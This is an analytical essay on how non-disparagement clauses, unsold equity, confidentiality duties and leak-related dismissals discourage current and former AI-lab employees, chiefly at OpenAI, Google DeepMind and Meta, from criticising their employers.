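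A typical interview mixes protected and unprotected remarks. If Google sued a former employee over an interview, the court would have to decide which remarks were protected, and she would have to pay her lawyers in the meantime. Section 43J improves her chance of winning on some remarks but does little to help her tell beforehand which ones those are.

### Evidence from void noncompetes

Nobody has measured how many people stay silent because of unenforceable bans on criticism. The closest evidence concerns noncompetes, because American states differ in whether their courts uphold them. *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (2021), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, estimated from a 2014 survey of 11,505 people in the labour force that about 18% had a noncompete at the time. In California, where courts refuse to enforce almost all noncompetes, the figure was about 19%.

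Employers therefore use the term about as often where it is void as where it is enforceable. Some may be counting on workers' ignorance, which is Sullivan's explanation. Others may operate in many states and send everyone the same form. That would be careless, but it would have the same effect on an employee who believed the term was binding.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by the same three researchers, examines whether unenforceable noncompetes change workers' behaviour. Employees with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were more likely to avoid competitors when they did, both in states that enforce the terms and in states that do not. They searched for jobs and received offers at about the same rate as other workers, but differed in which offers they accepted. Even in states that do not enforce noncompetes, many cited their noncompete as an important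 reason for turning down a competitor's offer.

These results are correlations. Companies do not assign noncompetes at random, and employees who sign them may be people who would have stayed anyway, which could produce the same pattern in every state. The reasons workers gave for refusing offers make this explanation less convincing, though people can misremember their reasons or give one that sounds more respectable.

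Prescott and Starr's later study of beliefs may explain the pattern. Roughly 70% of employees whose noncompetes were unenforceable thought a court would enforce them. Those who believed this also thought their employer was more likely to sue.

Prescott and Starr found that void noncompetes kept some influence even after people's beliefs about the law were corrected. This finding is most relevant to DeepMind, because Google gave staff there a somewhat similar correction on 30 October. But Prescott and Starr told people what the law was, while Google told staff what it intended to do. Employees might find Google's statement more reassuring than a legal summary, since only Google could sue them under the clause, or they might give it less weight because Google has an interest in ending the dispute.

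The survey covered ordinary American workers, many of whom had never had a reason to consult an employment lawyer, so the 70% figure should not be applied to AI researchers. DeepMind's researchers are probably wrong about the law less often, because they can more easily find out about section 43J and pay for advice. At least one of them already doubted that Google could enforce the ban.

If void noncompetes do reduce moves to competitors, void bans on criticism could plausibly have at least as strong an effect on people who remember signing them. A worker who ignores a noncompete usually gets something to weigh against the risk, such as a better job or a higher salary, whereas a former employee who criticises a lab often earns nothing, so a smaller threat is enough to stop her. Softening an article is also much easier than turning down a job, and no survey of job moves would detect it.

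### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Companies sometimes use these clauses, which makes a promise not to enforce them less reassuring. Meta used one in 2025 against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, as the company was then called. Facebook dismissed her in 2017, and the severance agreement she signed that year contained a non-disparagement clause. On 11 March 2025, Flatiron Books published *Careless People*, her highly critical memoir of the company.

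Meta took Wynn-Williams to arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator decides a contract dispute instead of a judge. The day after her book came out, Nicholas Gowen, an emergency arbitrator, ordered her to stop promoting it, to stop its further publication as far as she could, and to make no more disparaging or critical remarks about Meta. The order was provisional and rested on his finding that Meta would probably win its contract claim.

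Gowen did not rule on whether the book was true, and a claim under a non-disparagement clause did not require him to. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, nevertheless said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory" book should never have been published. Someone who read only that statement could easily have thought the arbitrator had found that she had lied.

At a Senate hearing in April 2025, where Wynn-Williams testified about Meta's dealings with China, Senator Josh Hawley said that Meta was threatening her with a $50,000 penalty for every time she mentioned the company in public. In September the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams was on the verge of bankruptcy. The Guardian then reported that the 2017 agreement set the $50,000 penalty for each material violation, and that Meta had not so far made her pay anything. Meta pointed out that she had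 entered into the agreement voluntarily.

A penalty affects what a person can safely do even when it has not been paid. If an arbitrator counted twenty interviews as separate breaches, Wynn-Williams would owe $1 million at $50,000 each. She also had to deal with the case itself, however much Meta finally recovered.

The order barred Wynn-Williams from promoting her account or answering Meta's criticisms of it in interviews. It did not bind the publisher, which kept selling the book. *Careless People* sold about 60,000 copies in its first week, helped by the attention that Meta's action brought. Those sales may encourage future authors, but a former employee without a book or publisher has more reason to worry about such an order.

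Meta had not told Wynn-Williams that it would leave her clause unenforced, so her case differs from DeepMind's and is not evidence that Google would break its word. But it does show that a company can enforce a ban on criticism almost eight years after someone signed it, and can obtain an order within a day of the offending publication. A DeepMind researcher has to predict whether Google will enforce its clause, over a period with no end date, and has only the company's assurance to go on.

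## Company shares held after leaving

Meta had to persuade an arbitrator to enforce its ban on Wynn-Williams criticizing the company. If a former employee still holds shares in a private company, the company can punish her more quietly by leaving her out of the next share sale. OpenAI had that power in 2024, and kept it even after promising not to enforce its ban on criticism.

A former employee with unsold shares also gains when the company does well, which may make her reluctant to criticise it even if nobody would punish her.

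### How shares become money

In an equity grant, a company promises an employee shares or share-like units as part of her pay. Start-up employees usually accept lower starting salaries in exchange for equity that could be worth millions if the company succeeds, according to Business Insider. The grant documents set conditions that last as long as the employee holds the equity, so a rule she barely noticed when she joined can matter years after she leaves.

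Employees' equity vests in instalments for as long as they stay. Those who leave early lose whatever hasn't vested, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic before his equity vested. They should be able to keep vested equity, but OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to cancel even that.

Next she needs a buyer, which at a private company usually means waiting for a tender offer or for the company to first list its shares on an exchange. In a tender offer, an outside investor usually provides the money, but the company decides when the sale happens, who may take part and how much each person may sell. The company has the most discretion over a former employee at this step.

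Once a former employee has sold her shares and received the cash, the company can no longer use them against her. It could still sue her over a contract, but it would have to win in court.

OpenAI has controlled when staff can donate their equity as well as when they can sell it. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025), the company again let current and former staff give eligible equity to charity, roughly 18 months after telling them to expect a donation round. A former employee who planned to donate their equity could therefore still depend on OpenAI's permission.

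### What OpenAI could do to former sellers

OpenAI initially left former employees out of one share sale and invited them only when it expanded the offer, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees*.

In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI's rules let the company exclude former employees from tender offers and force them to sell their equity. In at least one sale, former staff could sell only $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Earlier offers also penalised people who had left for a competitor, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*.

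Former employees who are forced to sell their shares get paid, unlike those excluded from selling. But they miss any later rise in the share price, which can be large when a company is growing quickly. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $500 billion in a share sale the following year. Each share's value rose by a smaller proportion because the company had issued new shares, but someone forced to sell at the earlier price would still have missed a large gain.

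Later in June 2024, OpenAI told employees that current and former staff would be able to take part equally in its annual tender offers. In the next big sale, in December, SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from about 400 eligible current and former employees. Everyone had the same $10 million limit, but a source told Goldman that current employees would get priority if people wanted to sell more than SoftBank would buy. OpenAI guaranteed current staff the full $10 million and former staff only $2 million.

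Former employees were still much better off than before, because they could sell up to $10 million if there was room. This apparently included people who had left for competitors. Goldman noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark seemed to qualify, if they still held OpenAI shares. If OpenAI was willing to let the leaders of its main rival sell, an ordinary critic had less reason to expect exclusion. However, OpenAI could still exclude an individual former employee, even under a rule that admitted them as a group. Vox had asked OpenAI to promise not to do this, but the June change, as CNBC reported it, did not include such a promise.

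### Why private companies control share sales

Private companies commonly control tender offers for their shares, and they have good reasons to. Buyers have limited money. In December 2024, staff were eligible to sell $2 billion of OpenAI stock, $400 million more than SoftBank would buy, so some might have had to sell less than they wanted. A company that needs to keep its engineers will naturally put them ahead of former employees.

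Private companies also have legal reasons to restrict share sales. American law can require a private company to publish regular financial reports once it has too many shareholders, and unrestricted sales to outsiders could push it over the limit. Sellers in a tender offer may also receive confidential financial information, which a company would not want to send to a rival's employee.

These reasons justify limits on the size of sales, priority for current staff and perhaps different treatment for competitors' employees, but not excluding someone because she gave an interview. A company can publish its limits in advance and apply them to everyone, so it has little need for a power to exclude individuals without explanation. It may never intend to use that power against critics, and its lawyers may just have wanted as much flexibility as possible, but a former employee who reads the documents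 can't know that.

### Saunders's fear of losing access

William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and signed its non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell his equity. By June OpenAI had told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. Even so, he told TIME that giving the interview meant he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars."

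Saunders's choice of the word "access" matters because owning shares did not guarantee that he could sell them. Altman had written on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and OpenAI had promised never to take it away. The company could have kept that promise and still excluded Saunders from every tender offer until it went public, leaving him with shares worth millions on paper that he could not turn into cash.

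His statement is good evidence that a former employee could still be afraid after the company had dropped its contractual threat. It does not show that OpenAI planned to exclude him, and no public report appears to show the company excluding a critic from a sale. He gave the interview before OpenAI said that former staff could take part equally, so he was describing the risk as he saw it under the old rules.

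Saunders spoke anyway, because he thought public discussion of the labs mattered more.

### Fear of exclusion and interest in the share price

A former employee who fears exclusion worries about what the company will do if it finds out she has spoken. If she only wants her shares to rise, she worries that criticism will lower their price, no matter who writes it.

Anonymity reduces former employees' fear of being excluded from share sales, because OpenAI cannot exclude an unidentified critic. A binding promise to let every former employee sell would end that fear. Neither measure removes their financial interest in the share price, so they would have to sell their shares to be free of both the fear and the interest.

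*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) describes how Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, criticised OpenAI despite having a strong interest in its share price. In a declaration signed in April 2025, he called Altman "a person of low integrity". He supported a court filing in Musk's case against the company, and told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, because a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. He was not describing retaliation. However, Markov worked for a competitor and presumably had equity there too, which may have softened the loss.

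Most criticism would not measurably change the value of a large lab. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A 1% fall would cost someone with $4 million of its shares $40,000, but an article would have to reduce the company's value by $12.5 billion to cause that fall. A successful lawsuit or a strict new law could plausibly do so. A shareholder who makes this calculation would therefore likely be more reluctant to support litigation or regulation than to describe a poor safety test.

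Shares may also discourage criticism without any deliberate calculation. A former employee whose retirement depends on the company may prefer to believe that it is well run. That belief would make her less inclined to criticise it, and she would not feel that she was holding back. An interview would not reveal this influence, because she would sincerely say that she had no complaint.

Researchers who move between labs may hold shares in several of them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some want equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public. A person who holds shares in both has less to lose by criticising one company than by arguing that the whole industry should slow down.

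### A worked example

Consider an invented former employee who has $4 million of unsold equity and $200,000 of other wealth. She thinks that if she criticises the company in public, there is a 3% chance that she will lose the equity completely. Her expected loss is

0.03 × $4,000,000 = $120,000.

This understates the cost for most people, because losing almost everything hurts more than the average suggests. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, the gamble is worth as much to her as a certain wealth of

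$4,200,000^0.97 × $200,000^0.03 ≈ $3,833,000.

That is about $367,000 less than the $4.2 million she has now, so she would give up that much to avoid the risk. This is roughly three times her expected loss. If she thought the chance was only 1%, she would still give up about $126,000.

If she sells half of her equity and pays no tax on it, a 3% chance of losing the other $2 million would cost her about $81,000 by the same method. Selling half the shares removes more than three-quarters of the cost because she would be comfortable even if she lost the rest. The cost falls to zero once she has sold everything. The $2 million that OpenAI guaranteed to former sellers in December 2024 could have made a large difference to someone in her position.

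The model depends heavily on the 3%, which is made up. Nobody knows what probabilities real former employees have in mind, and total loss is the worst case, since exclusion from one sale may only delay the money. The model also doesn't suit someone who plans to give her shares away, because she might care mainly about the average amount that reaches the charity. But some evidence suggests that people with a lot of equity worry about losing their security. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients who are already very successful often ask what would happen if their luck changed, though she was talking about careers rather than criticism of employers.

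### Whether people speak after they can sell

If unsold equity keeps people quiet, criticism should increase after they have had a chance to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have both repeatedly let former staff take part in share sales. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that early employees and investors at the two companies sold about $14 billion of shares in five years. OpenAI held at least eight sales in that time. Anthropic held its first in May 2025 and arranged another in early 2026.

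Events in the months after OpenAI's December 2024 share sale fit the prediction. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees, including Saunders and Markov, asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. On 23 April, Goldman (2025) reported that nine former OpenAI employees had signed an open letter opposing the company's plan to restructure.

The restructuring is a simpler explanation for the timing. It gave former employees who cared about OpenAI's nonprofit mission a new reason to speak and a court case to do it in. Four of the twelve (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright) had already signed the *Right to Warn* letter under their own names in June 2024, six months before the sale. Markov still had much of his savings in OpenAI when he spoke. No public record shows which of the others had sold shares.

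OpenAI's next large sale gave people more money and even less reason to depend on the company. Clark (2025) reported in August, in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, that current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares. In October, each seller could sell up to $30 million, and about 75 of some 600 people reached that limit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. By June 2026, OpenAI was planning another sale, Wilson wrote.

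Repeated share sales may not free former employees to criticize the company as quickly as expected. Anyone who holds more shares than the limit lets them sell, or who hopes the price will rise further, keeps some and has to think about next year's sale. They may also stay quiet when a sale is only months away. Others may sell all their shares and still not speak out because they have no criticism to make.

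Andrew Ho's case goes against the prediction. He left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of shares that he could not sell until after the company went public. They were a huge part of his wealth. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*. The morning after he left, he wrote on X that the frontier labs were overvalued and urged his former colleagues to sell if they could. He publicly argued that the shares might halve in value.

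Ho's case shows that neither kind of financial pressure silences everyone. But he was criticising a share price, which is less likely to anger a company than an account of its safety failures. He was also starting a business that would sell training data to frontier labs, so he evidently did not expect them to refuse to deal with him because of his remarks. He suspected that most of his former colleagues did not dwell on the value of their equity at all. If he is right, few of them are making anything like the calculation in the worked example.

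Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for years, so DeepMind employees can sell their vested Alphabet shares without a tender offer. Some would still discuss their contracts only anonymously, and fear of exclusion from a share sale cannot explain their caution. However, they still had jobs to protect, so their caution is weaker evidence about people who have left.

### What a flotation changes

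After a company goes public, shareholders can sell on the stock market without the company choosing who may sell, but usually only after a delay. Existing shareholders agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, so that they do not flood the market. Lock-ups are routine enough that the law firm Cooley includes them in its model prospectus text, *Shares eligible for future sale*. A lock-up applies to whole groups of holders and follows dates or events set in advance, unlike a power to exclude individuals.

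Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. Employees could sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the first releases cover both former and current employees. The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

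A former Anthropic employee with $4 million of shares at the listing price could therefore sell about $400,000 of them at once. The company would be much less able to punish her through the rest, because a published schedule would set when she could sell them. She would still want the share price to stay up. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the price opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the end of the second day. By December it was 45% above the listing price. The effect of one person's criticism would be very hard to find in movements of that size.

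OpenAI's former staff will have to wait longer to sell their shares. Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). That autumn its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales from enterprises*, 2026). People like Ho must wait for the IPO and then for the lock-up to end, while those who qualify for tender offers still depend on OpenAI to hold them.

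Anthropic's schedule allows a better test. Researchers could count public criticism by its former employees before and after each release of shares, and compare it with criticism by former OpenAI employees over the same months. If fear of exclusion matters most, Anthropic's former staff should have become freer to speak on the day of the listing, even with 90% of their shares unsold. If their interest in the share price matters more, any increase in criticism should come later, as they sell.

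## Confidentiality duties and dismissals over leaks

A former employee who has sold all her shares and been released in writing from her non-disparagement clause still cannot freely describe what she saw at work, because her confidentiality agreement remains in force and covers most of what she knows that outsiders don't. Labs dismiss people for breaking confidentiality, and each dismissal may make others more careful, including people who have already left.

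### What confidentiality still forbids

Labs have a better case for confidentiality than for bans on criticism. A rival that learned how OpenAI trains its models could save months of work, and a description of a security flaw could help a thief. That is probably one reason why OpenAI responded to the outcry over its exit agreements by dropping the ban on criticism but keeping the confidentiality rules.

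In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi quotes Beth Barnes's point that confidentiality agreements already prohibit any criticism based on something a person observed inside a lab. Even without a non-disparagement clause, a former employee can therefore say only what a well-read outsider could have said.

Suppose she says on the radio that her old lab tests its models too hastily. That is an opinion, and the company would struggle to find a secret in it. If she says that the testers asked for three weeks to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and got four days, she gives listeners something they can investigate and the company something it can sue over. The company need not show that she was unfair or wrong, and the more accurate her account, the clearer the breach. A critic who stays general for this reason may then hear that she has nothing to report, which is the complaint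 behind the title of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* quotes Jacob Hilton explaining that OpenAI's sign-on agreements threatened the vested equity of anyone the company dismissed for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality. OpenAI has since retracted that clause.

Barnes also counted stricter enforcement of confidentiality among the informal ways a lab can make a critic's life harder. Researchers at different labs talk constantly, and some surely say more than the rules allow. A company that enforced those rules mainly against critics could punish criticism and still cite a genuine breach each time.

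### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024, focused on confidentiality. Thirteen people signed it, six of them anonymously. Time reported that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known scientists, endorsed the letter.

The signatories reasoned that AI companies have strong financial motives to avoid oversight and that governments do not yet provide it, so current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower laws insufficient because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks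 were not yet regulated.

Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities. If the staff who run the tests find they have too little time to follow the plan, the company has broken a promise but perhaps no law. The staff can tell only the company, and the public cannot see that anything went wrong.

The signatories asked labs to make four commitments, some of which later laws have taken up:

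1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert body.
3. It will support open criticism, including criticism addressed to the public, as long as people protect trade secrets.
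4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The demand about publishing confidential information was the most disputed. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblowers need some protection, but thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He argued that labs had always let staff talk about the dangers of AI provided they kept secrets, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if that trust broke down. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in discussions about launches knowing that she might delay them.

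The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should use it first, so "carte blanche" overstates what they wanted. But they did not say who would decide that the channel had failed, and an employee already convinced of a danger could easily reach that conclusion alone. thezvi also thought the demand went too far, because he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage and did not believe any promise not to retaliate would be credible. But he considered it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue people for sounding the alarm. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both signed, replied that they wanted a procedure people would really use. thezvi thought that OpenAI, at least, would probably not build one unless failing to do so had consequences.

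Hilton's remark that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" was about this kind of disclosure. Former employees risk only the lawsuit. Not everyone who signed the letter was holding back a warning. Neel Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic and had signed because he thought every lab should guarantee the right to warn.

### Gebru and Aschenbrenner

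A company cannot dismiss someone who no longer works there. But when it dismisses a current employee, other employees see how it interprets its rules and treats dissent, and they remember this after they leave.

Timnit Gebru's employment at Google, where she co-led the AI ethics team, ended in December 2020. She had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, and Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and cited a critical email she had sent to an internal mailing list. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and was submitted too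 late for proper review.

Nobody accused Gebru of a leak, but two months after she left, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led their team, and said that Mitchell had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports at the time, Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

OpenAI cited confidentiality as its reason for firing Leopold Aschenbrenner. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that the company had fired him and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves.

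Aschenbrenner later gave his own account on a podcast. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says that human resources gave him a formal warning for this, and that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned again. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Aschenbrenner says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the only secret OpenAI pointed to was a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028.

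OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation. A spokesperson later said that the company appreciated the concerns he raised and that they had not led to his departure. Outsiders have only his word for what OpenAI told him in private. If his account is accurate, though, keeping details vague offers less protection than it appears to, because a company can treat even a rough date as confidential.

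Aschenbrenner lost his job shortly before his first equity would have vested. thezvi puts the equity's value at close to a million dollars and reports that OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit papers. He refused to sign, so he was free to tell this story.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

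All three were known for speaking their minds. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, collects some of their recent public posts. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Wang and 1,385 other people had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", then added that he was very happy the company allowed him to say so.

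Their main concern inside the company was monitorability, people's ability to follow what a model is thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of bad behaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged companies to preserve monitorability. Newer designs could reason for longer without writing as much down, which might make them more capable and harder to monitor. Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote a draft plan under which AI developers would not use these designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal at OpenAI. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

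Korbak had a separate reason to talk to outsiders because he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information published an article claiming that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what followed. Security staff called three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the company believed Greenblatt was behind the leak, and its staff wanted to read the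 researchers' Signal messages with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

They describe three different explanations:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. His reply was that "talking to METR was my job."
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.
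- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, its technical staff had ignored her request to remove it, and she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

On 8 October, about a week after losing their jobs, they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. They also wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate in ways" that had been normal until the week before. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* notes their claim that the communication with outside parties was coordinated with board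 members and senior executives.

They made three modest requests: that OpenAI bring in outside safety assessors as it had promised, preserve monitorability, and let its researchers keep talking to the wider safety field under clear rules.

OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. The company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the three about monitorability and outside assessors, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It told NPR, as KJZZ reported, that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

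### Leak or pretext

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled, and it has given no public evidence that any of them was the source for The Information. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued that the stated reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, although the meetings took place at the same time. Wang's case gives his argument some support. OpenAI's spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the email access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

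The simultaneous meetings are weaker evidence than Wiblin suggests. A company that believed three people were involved in one leak would want to tell them all at once, before they could warn each other or delete anything, and it might well have found a different violation in each case. The use of disappearing messages can also support either side. Korbak calls it basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But it left OpenAI unable to check what two employees had told an outsider it suspected, and the company had not approved Signal for work. OpenAI said the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

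If OpenAI fired the three researchers to punish criticism, it was very selective. More than a thousand people at the leading labs had signed the petition for a slowdown, and Korbak had complained about his employer in public without immediate consequences. He believes he was fired for his months of warnings about monitorability, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Those warnings concerned the design of OpenAI's newest models, which is both a safety question and one of the company's most valuable secrets. Either an honest leak investigation or a purge of people who objected to the design could therefore have led to the same three firings.

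Confidentiality also makes the dispute hard to resolve, because neither a researcher nor the company can publicly prove whether a document contained secrets without revealing what was in it. OpenAI may also have legal reasons to say little about former staff. But it could have given the three a written explanation, which they say it never did.

### What colleagues can infer

The other employees had to decide what to make of this without seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives a rough picture of how a reasonable colleague might do it. Her new odds that the company punishes critics are

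old odds × (chance of such a dismissal if it punishes critics ÷ chance if it does not).

Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that OpenAI punishes critics, and that a disputed dismissal of an outspoken researcher is four times as likely at a company that does. One such dismissal raises her estimate to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and a second raises it to 80%, or 4 to 1. A general denial would hardly lower it, because OpenAI would issue one whether or not it was true. Only details that a guilty company could not supply would lower her estimate.

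The invented factor of four matters a great deal here, and it is easy to set too high. Far more people hear about it when a lab dismisses a well-known safety advocate for leaking than when it dismisses a quiet engineer, so a colleague who judges by the cases she has heard of will overestimate how often critics are the ones who lose their jobs. Disputed dismissals at OpenAI also differ from one another. In February 2026, KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* mentioned a safety executive whom the company had fired after she opposed its plans for AI-generated erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". That case did not involve a leak, but Wang may have had cases like it in mind when she wrote that the three "were not the first".

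The evidence that colleagues became afraid still comes from the three themselves. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal in October that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly. Fear would explain their silence, but so would an ordinary reluctance to discuss other people's dismissals.

All three dismissed researchers criticised OpenAI openly within days, when the company could no longer threaten their jobs. Two people who had left earlier joined them. Pamela Mishkin wrote that the dismissals would chill dissent, and Girish Sastry accused OpenAI of giving vague explanations and waiting for the story to fade. The episode seems to have made at least a few former employees more vocal, though there would be no public record of those who decided to keep quiet.

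Leak investigations can frighten former employees who still have friends at the company. If security staff can ask to see an employee's private chats, a former colleague's questions could get that employee into trouble. A considerate critic might stop asking, and her knowledge of the company would go out of date sooner.

### Developments since the letter

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. Citing The New York Times, they added that two other employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the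 attack on Hugging Face. Executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

By then Balesni had allowed for a more innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell outside auditors what was really going on.

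The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. However, thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors will have no access to the company's Slack and can talk only to certain people. Apollo may not publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

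A rule like this guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also means that an employee who tells an assessor about a problem cannot count on the public hearing about it. The three former researchers objected that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and saw it as a retreat from Altman's promise of access similar to what employees have.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

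Hilton also feared a claim for damages. Labs do sue former staff over secrets. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. That case is about taking a company's technology to a rival, so it is weak evidence of how xAI would treat a critic.

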